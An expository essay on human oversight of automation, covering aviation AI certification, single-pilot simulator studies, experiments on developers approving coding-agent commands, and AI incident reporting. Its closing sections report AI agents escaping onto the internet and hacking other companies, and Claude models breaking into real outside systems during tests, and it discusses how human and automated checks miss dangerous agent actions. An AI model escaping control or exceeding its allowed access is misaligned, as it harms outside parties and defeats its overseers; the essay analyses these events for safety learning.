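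Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera to recognise runways. Engineers can specify the result, but nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so they train a neural network on labelled pictures. An inspector then has nothing to trace back to a requirement. Testers of conventional software also check that their tests have run every line of code, but this check shows little about a neural network because almost the same lines run for every picture.

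The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a learned model's behaviour depends on its data and training, so regulators have to examine those too. Suppose the camera's test set has 100,000 pictures, of which 200 show snow, and the model gets 40 of the snowy ones wrong and all the others right. Its overall score is 99.96 per cent, but it fails on one snowy picture in five. Even if it got all 100,000 right, the test would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about one picture in 33,000. That assumes the pictures are independent, which successive frames from one landing are not.

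### The European proposal and the American roadmap

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 0 gathers and analyses information without a link to a decision. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 needs little or no real-time human intervention. The table uses the finer divisions listed in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* and adds an invented example.

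| Level | What the AI does | With a storm ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person with machine learning | Marks the storm on the display |
| 1B | Helps the person think through a problem | Suggests a way round it |
| 2A | Completes tasks that the person sets | Flies a detour when the pilot asks for one |
| 2B | Takes initiative and negotiates | Proposes a detour unprompted, and revises it when the pilot raises a concern about fuel |
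| 3A | Runs the operation, though a person can intervene | Flies the detour unless the pilot stops it |
| 3B | Runs the operation without possible intervention | Flies the detour, and the pilot cannot stop it |

The largest change may come between 2A and 2B, because civil cockpits do not yet have a machine that negotiates with the pilots.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" that covers Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA, it responds to the European Union's AI Act and aims to maintain the current level of safety. For the runway camera, EASA's framework would require the manufacturer to do roughly the following:

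1. Define the camera's task and the conditions in which crews may use it, such as daylight approaches to paved runways.
2. Show that the pictures represent those conditions and have correct labels.
3. Test the model on new pictures, and on disturbed ones such as those taken through a wet lens.
4. Connect the results to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.
5. Control changes to the model, and monitor it in service in case conditions drift away from the training data.

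The human factors part calls for a clear and workable role for the pilot, including training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. That question would have been worth asking about Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds. Cockpit equipment must still meet the European counterpart of rule 25.1302, on designing for crew error.

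EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. A tool may need no approval of its own if everything it produces is fully and independently verified. But if people do the verifying, research on complacency suggests that their checks will weaken as the tool proves reliable. A manufacturer that relies on this exemption should therefore have to show that the checks find errors.

The rule was still a proposal in September 2026. EASA had issued a draft of the third edition of its AI guidance that June. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

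The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, which stops learning before installation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test and approve a fixed version, but tests of a changing system go out of date. The FAA prefers to start with lower-risk uses, work within existing rules and draw on industry standards. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because that can obscure who is responsible. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" for Level 2. Despite this difference in vocabulary, both regulators want gradual introduction and more evidence where the risk is greater. The main difference is that the American roadmap is a plan, while Europe's proposal contains detailed draft specifications.

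### Turning research into 165 requirements

Design teams need more specific questions than a regulator, who can ask for a "workable" human role. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes how researchers on the European project HAIKU developed these questions. They reviewed seventy years of human factors research, looked for gaps in existing aviation requirements, and wrote 165 new requirements in language designers could use. The new requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready for the system.

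The table shows how research findings can become requirements of this kind. Its questions and tests are invented examples for software that helps pilots choose another airport.

| Research finding | Question for the design team | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message | Can pilots check the advice against separate evidence? | Recommend a closed airport and see whether crews reject it |
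| Pilots lost track of what their flight computers would do next | Can pilots predict what will happen if they accept? | Ask them before they press the button |
| Thinking skills fade without practice | Can pilots still do the task when the software fails? | Switch it off during a diversion |

The project tried its requirements on three prototypes. One directs a lone pilot to the right instruments after a sudden shock, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The second helps a crew choose a new destination, taking account of fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The third does repetitive tasks for an air traffic controller at a remote tower, and can take some actions unless the controller vetoes them.

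The early trials suggested that the requirements worked for designs at different stages and with different degrees of autonomy, and that the design teams found them acceptable. Acceptance matters because designers tend to ignore a checklist they find unworkable. But the trials did not test whether pilots make fewer errors with the resulting designs, and the same project created both the requirements and the prototypes. The paper also acknowledges that the review behind the requirements relied partly on its author's judgement.

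### One pilot awake

European rules require two pilots on large airliners. One pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Manufacturers proposed longer, more routine rest periods under *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. *Single-pilot operations* (SiPO) would have one pilot for the whole flight.

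EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study both ideas. Their larger experiment ran in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* that nine crews each flew two scenarios. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When called back, the captain was supposed to watch without acting or helping to make decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay allowed for *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking.

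In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then needed a hospital, while bad weather closed the nearest major airport. The pilots, flying alone, rated their mental workload at a median of 3 out of 10. In the other scenario, one hydraulic system failed while the captain was away and a second failed as the captain sat down. The median rating was 7.9. Two pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave zero, so an average would not show how close some were to their limit.

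All nine pilots switched off the correct hydraulic pumps. They had more trouble with decisions. In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

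Deciding to wake the captain was also difficult. Five of the nine pilots dealing with the sick passenger waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Some said they did not want to wake a senior colleague without good reason. The captains found it hard to sit and watch. In 11 of the 18 flights they started helping before the 15 minutes were up, so the workload scores probably understate how much work the other pilot would have had alone.

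No ordinary two-pilot crews flew the same scenarios, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes a second pilot would have prevented. The captains also did not actually sleep. Several pilots said that the A350's automation made the hydraulic failure manageable, and that the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

### Asleep in the next seat

A smaller experiment used real sleep. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) wanted ten crews to fly an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, on two visits each, but in ten months they found only five crews willing to come once. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat, wearing electrodes that recorded the sleep.

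Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours, and the sleeping pilots averaged 99 minutes of sleep. In the other three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later.

The suddenly woken crews dealt with the fire almost as quickly as the others. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes rather than 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes rather than 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs. Speed may also be the wrong measure, because sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more. The pilots with usable recordings had woken from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably have been worse.

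The captains who stayed on duty may be the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew alone for the full period rated their boredom at 6 out of 7. They could not use coffee or food to stay alert as they normally would, and they avoided moving or calling the cabin crew in case they woke their colleague. But they were also short of sleep, and the experiment again had no normal two-pilot crew for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start.

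### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

In June 2025 the project concluded that nobody could currently show that flying with one pilot in the cruise was as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) bases this mainly on three unsolved problems: detecting that the lone pilot is unwell, replacing the checks that pilots make on each other, and coping with sleep inertia. The table adds toilet breaks, which the report considers a practical obstacle.

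| What the second pilot does now | The difficulty with one pilot in the cruise | What a new cockpit would need |
|---|---|---|
| Notices when a colleague is ill or drowsy | Colleagues took 90 seconds on average in one simulation, and sensors are worse at detecting subtle impairment | Detection as good as a colleague's, and automatic control until the resting pilot takes over |
| Checks actions and decisions | A lone pilot may repeat the original mistake when checking it | Independent checks, including of unexpected decisions |
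| Takes over or shares work immediately | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes | Enough automation to keep the work manageable for one pilot during that time |
| Covers a toilet break | Pilots need one about every two hours on average, but would fly alone for two and a half | A safe way to leave the seat |

EASA limited its conclusion to "the current cockpit design" and to what the research could show, so the study doesn't rule out eMCO in a different cockpit. It also didn't prove that eMCO is more dangerous, which would have required far more crews and a two-pilot comparison. EASA's condition for allowing eMCO is equal or better safety, and the manufacturers have to prove that they can meet it. They had not given the researchers details of their planned systems for detecting incapacitation or briefing a pilot who has just woken up, so nobody could assess whether those systems would work.

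The missing safeguard matters because impairment may be fairly common. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing a subtle impairment in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, about one in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours would include an episode that a colleague would have noticed. The estimate is rough because the survey did not define subtle impairment and relied on pilots' memories.

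The case for one pilot throughout the flight is weaker still. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from the 1980s. When pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely in all 51 cases. Charter flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison still shows the value of having a second pilot who can take over, though accident records may omit charter flights that ended safely.

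Some small business jets already fly with one pilot, and some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because they carry far fewer people. An airliner with one pilot would have to be able to take off, choose an airport and land by itself. The pilot would then mostly watch it and deal with whatever its designers had not foreseen, which is the job Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

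A ground operator could serve as the second pilot instead. If each operator helped only one flight, the airline would still pay two people. Operators who supervised several flights might be bored until something suddenly went wrong. The arrangement would also depend on a secure and reliable radio link.

### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate much of cruising flight and that further automation can make up for the absent pilot. A 2022 Airbus presentation, which Rutten and colleagues summarise, listed aims that match most of the problems in the table, including managing drowsiness, reducing errors and allowing safe toilet breaks. It did not explain in detail how to achieve them. Planned sleep could also leave pilots more alert for landing, though in the A320 experiment only one of the two pilots who had the full rest was clearly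 less tired than the captain soon afterwards.

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in smaller crews, because an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights would be cheaper to operate. The saving depends on regulators letting crews work longer in return for sleeping on board. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that European regulators planned to allow this, and they expected little financial benefit without it. The change would also add a risk. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because one pilot had slept, waking that pilot early might force the crew to land elsewhere. Pilots in the A350 study feared this, and some had already hesitated to wake the captain even when nothing was at stake.

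International federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) put the opposing case to the UN's aviation agency in August 2025. Their *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* argues that automation should assist two pilots and never replace one. It also points out that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones, which solo flying would reduce. Pilots in the A320 experiment raised the same concern. ITF's campaign page *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

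The unions have an interest too, since their members' jobs are at stake, and they sometimes claim more than the research supports. They cite the European study as showing that a lone pilot becomes more fatigued, but that evidence came from five tired captains with no comparison group. They also call the risks intolerable, whereas the study found only that nobody could yet show equal safety. Their strongest argument is that nothing replaces a colleague who can question an unexpected decision.

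Both sides can cite a newer survey, commissioned by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of 7,200 pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. The result makes leaving one pilot alone look riskier, but it also suggests that pilots need more rest than they get and that two-pilot crews are not always as alert as people assume when comparing them with a single pilot.

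EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, EASA turned to what *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) describes as a "smart cockpit", with new aids that airlines would first use with two pilots. Flying with two pilots allows a fair test of a drowsiness sensor, because the second pilot can report what it misses, but it cannot show how well a pilot copes alone. Testing that would require larger simulator trials with real sleep, night flights and ordinary two-pilot crews for comparison.

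## People supervising AI agents: what the experiments show

An airliner has a second pilot who can question a colleague's decision, but a programmer supervising a coding agent usually has nobody in that role. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and found that only 21 per cent relied on another developer to review the agent's code.

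A coding agent reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Many agents stop before a risky step, show the person the command and wait for them to approve or reject it, which puts the person in the loop. A command can delete data or expose a password, and reading the finished code may not reveal the damage.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment on these approvals comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had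 changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Before the agent takes an action, auto mode checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it. Among those who saw it after 50 or more requests, about 5 per cent did, while the check's performance stayed flat. Mackworth's volunteers also got worse with time, but much less sharply. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the drop comes from differences between the testers.

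Signal detection theory also requires a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report for the testers. Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of permission requests in ordinary work. If we use that as a rough false-alarm rate, the testers' sensitivity, d′, was about 0.8, falling to about 0.2 late in a session. By then, testers were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than users are to reject an everyday one. The estimate is crude because it combines two groups of people and because users may reject harmless commands for reasons unrelated to danger.

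Judging the check also requires its false-alarm rate, because software that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions had at least one blocked action, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it benefits when customers let agents work for longer. It published the study a week before making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wanted more independent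 confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the overall rates of harm would be equal if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

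### How much does the person add to the check?

The study's figures show how often each caught what the other missed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. If their errors had been independent, the people would have caught about 16 (13.6 per cent) of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large less than one time in a hundred.

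The most likely explanation is that some commands were hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini described the same weakness in backup programs. As a backup to this check, people therefore added even less than their 13.6 per cent suggests, and testers had to answer every request in 1,053 sessions to catch those six commands.

People might do better if they saw only the doubtful cases, because they would get fewer requests and a larger share would deserve rejection. Auto mode works a little like this. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode gives way to manual approval. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 1,053-tester study did not measure how well people judge doubtful cases or high-stakes changes.

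### What people approve and what they stop

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives once, when the user is thinking about what they want, while a command may be one of fifty and is often cryptic. Many of the users who rejected plans presumably just wanted something done differently, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users detect problems. But it does suggest that people will still read and object when asked something they can answer.

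Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

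Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 per cent compared with 43 per cent). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The sample was not representative, and the survey relied on people's memories of what they did.

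Developers who inspected *diffs*, which list what the agent changed, were less likely to allow several of the riskiest actions, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

Low scrutiny of each request might matter less if people supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from before auto mode became the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a person's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. In military automation, this would be called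 a move from in the loop to on the loop.

That is plausible, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same rise in interruptions as small. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting is a good way to correct an agent that has spent ten minutes building the wrong thing, but it is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes a second.

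Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Klein and colleagues wanted this kind of signal from a machine teammate, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

### Wrong code that passed its tests

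Besides approving commands, the person supervising an agent has to judge the finished work, where no single line stands out as alarming.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible failure, which a built-in test caught and explained. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the test. Participants were told that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code.

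One task was to add up a customer's charges. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. As the table shows, lack of effort does not explain most of the 43 they left unfixed.

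| How far the checking got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people only did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five others, a result on the screen exposed the defect but people did not notice it, much like some of Sarter and Woods's pilots.

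Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill was a better indicator, as Vaccaro and colleagues' work would suggest. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

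After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent, though practice could explain some of the gain. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, but they did not check more often. Their average confidence barely changed.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, but there is reason to be more cautious. People who had not yet met a visible failure in that round caught about 39 per cent of silent defects. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level instead of dropping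 to 9 per cent. With 11 tasks from six people, chance or an unusually hard task may explain much of the drop. Task difficulty varied widely, with fix rates ranging from 8 to 75 per cent.

### Rules written before the agent starts

If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they could decide earlier, as a commander can set limits before activating a weapon. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant might read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or buy a $25 lounge pass.

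One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the others to the user. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach requests that people approved |
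|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model refers some actions | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make those decisions during the task, which they were trying to avoid. Users personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. No task that day required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

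The second group's results bear on the idea of showing people only the doubtful cases. The AI model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to users, but users still approved them 46 per cent of the time.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action, people still approved 61 per cent of the overreach requests under their own rules, compared with 32 per cent when they reviewed every request case by case.

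People who wrote rules in advance may have approved more because they felt the rules were already protecting them, but Yan did not test this. Their difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while their difference from the AI-model group did not. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had finished, though the original participants showed a similar pattern. The day was simulated, so nobody lost money or privacy. The trial doesn't show that advance rules can't work, because its four categories were too broad for many people to commit to. Narrower ones, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have settled more decisions.

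### Does supervising make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they consider a more fundamental problem than tired people clicking through requests.

Developers cannot test every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get their own work done. The agent's plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them, and the user's attention slips. Over time, the user also loses the skill needed to judge the work, and newcomers may never acquire it, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

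Their last step has no counterpart in Bainbridge, because a flight computer of the 1980s did not change in response to its pilots' inattention. Developers, however, train AI models partly on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign of good work. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next round of supervision even weaker.

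Poor detection is well documented, and at least one large study supports the decline within a session. The claim about lasting damage to skill is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, including an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, but writing with AI is not the same as supervising an agent. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful, which could be fatigue or reasonable trust in a tool that had worked well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at catching defects than others, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than less experienced ones. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents. The feedback loop through training is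 a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent requests authority to act. The second is that better displays and explanations will help. They agree, but doubt that these can prevent fatigue or replace missing expertise, and note that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences would carry over those people's weaknesses.

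Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks only for properties that require no judgement, and want people to decide the rest. Anthropic's numbers are a harder challenge to this position. Its auto mode also judges whether an action fits what the user intended, and it did far better than people in the one large comparison. If that result holds up in independent tests, the case for asking a person about every command becomes very weak, and Mitchell and colleagues' argument applies mainly to decisions that a machine cannot yet make reliably.

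### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, most of them from earlier research on automation and decision-making. The table lists several of them alongside the evidence from people supervising agents.

| Remedy | In practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Software screens each action first | 89% of dangerous commands blocked, against 13.6% by people |
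| Fewer, larger decisions | The person reviews a plan or a finished batch of changes | Users reject 39% of plans, but participants missed most silent defects in finished code |
| Limits set in advance | The agent may not spend or delete without permission | Weaker protection in Yan's trial, where most rules said "ask" |
| Clearer displays | The interface directs attention to likely errors | Faster detection in one small experiment |
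| Planted errors | Known mistakes test whether the reviewer is still looking | The 1,053-tester study shows that the method can measure attention, not that it improves it |
| Committing first | The person records a decision before seeing the agent's | No test in these studies |
| Breaks, rotation and work without AI | People rest, change tasks and keep their own skills | No test in these studies, though breaks restored Mackworth's volunteers |

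The display experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had only 12 participants. They found an agent's errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with a redesigned interface. This is useful, but it doesn't mean they found more errors.

Some remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that adds such safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. They also warn that measuring how closely employees review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge the employees' performance.

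Planted errors may be worth using despite that drawback, because they measure how people perform in the actual job. If a team gives each reviewer one dangerous-looking but harmless request every working day, each will have about 20 results after a month. That is enough to distinguish someone who catches 80 per cent from someone who catches 14 per cent, but not 14 per cent from 25. Signal detection research suggests that reviewers stop objecting partly because they learn that almost every request is harmless. If so, regularly seeing planted requests that look dangerous could also make them more willing to reject a real one.

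## Which aviation and military practices carry over to AI development

A company can choose whether to plant errors to test its reviewers, and it can keep the results private. Airlines and aircraft makers have less freedom, because regulators approve their aircraft, investigators publish the causes of their crashes, and NASA collects reports of their crews' mistakes. AI developers in 2026 have partial versions of these arrangements, most of them voluntary.

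### The argument for borrowing

Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024), want AI designers to start from Bainbridge's paper, because the problems she found in plants and cockpits also arise when people work with AI. They draw four familiar lessons from aviation, about vigilance, taking over from automation, lost skills and misplaced trust.

Sellen and Horvitz use the aviation meaning of "co-pilot" as a model for AI products. A co-pilot works under the pilot's direction, and the pilot makes the critical decisions and is responsible for them. They want AI products to involve the user throughout a task and to show how confident the system is in each answer. They also want designers to consider having the AI monitor the person, as a spelling checker does, and to search usage data for signs that people have stopped questioning the output.

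Sellen and Horvitz's advice is better than the co-pilot metaphor. Both pilots of an airliner are able and licensed to fly it, whereas a coding agent writes most of the program, and the person in charge may not be able to write it at all. Sellen and Horvitz also put obedience first among a co-pilot's qualities, although one of their examples is the Tenerife crash, where the crew deferred too much.

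Kahn and colleagues draw on accidents involving cars, airliners and missile systems to argue that organisations can tackle automation bias. They recommend standards for what users must understand, consistent design, and policies that keep up with the technology. They don't expect a person in the loop to prevent every accident. Over-reliance appeared in all three settings, which is some reason to expect it in AI products too.

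### Reporting incidents

AI has no equivalent of the protected reports that pilots send to NASA. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's CSET, draws on more than 200 of its cases. But the archive depends on somebody noticing a harm and making it public, so it will leave out most near misses. California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, but it is aimed at grave events.

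Slow disclosure keeps others from acting on a warning. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet in May 2026. In July, the agents began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the same account, OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July. If their dates are right, other developers lost about two months in which they could have looked for the same problem, much as TWA never received United's warning about the approach to Washington.

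Protecting people from punishment for reporting would not have been enough, because sometimes nobody knows there is anything to report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

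Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No airline has records like these, which let a developer look for problems without waiting for someone to admit to them. But the first stage of the search looked only for signs of internet access, so it could not find other kinds of trouble. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged, and may have missed misbehaviour that it does not recognise as such.

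The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed the finished model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict METR, because it happened in a test, but it shows how long an incident can go unnoticed even when the developer has a complete record of it.

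### Investigating them

Crash investigators work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer, and the law gives them access to the evidence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its own account, and the research groups METR and Redwood published an outside one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI mostly confirmed what people already knew and said little about its own decisions or safety culture, and he found the outside account far more alarming. He is one commentator with strong views about AI risk, but Ding noticed a similar gap in the Navy's report on the Vincennes, which never mentioned the company that built Aegis.

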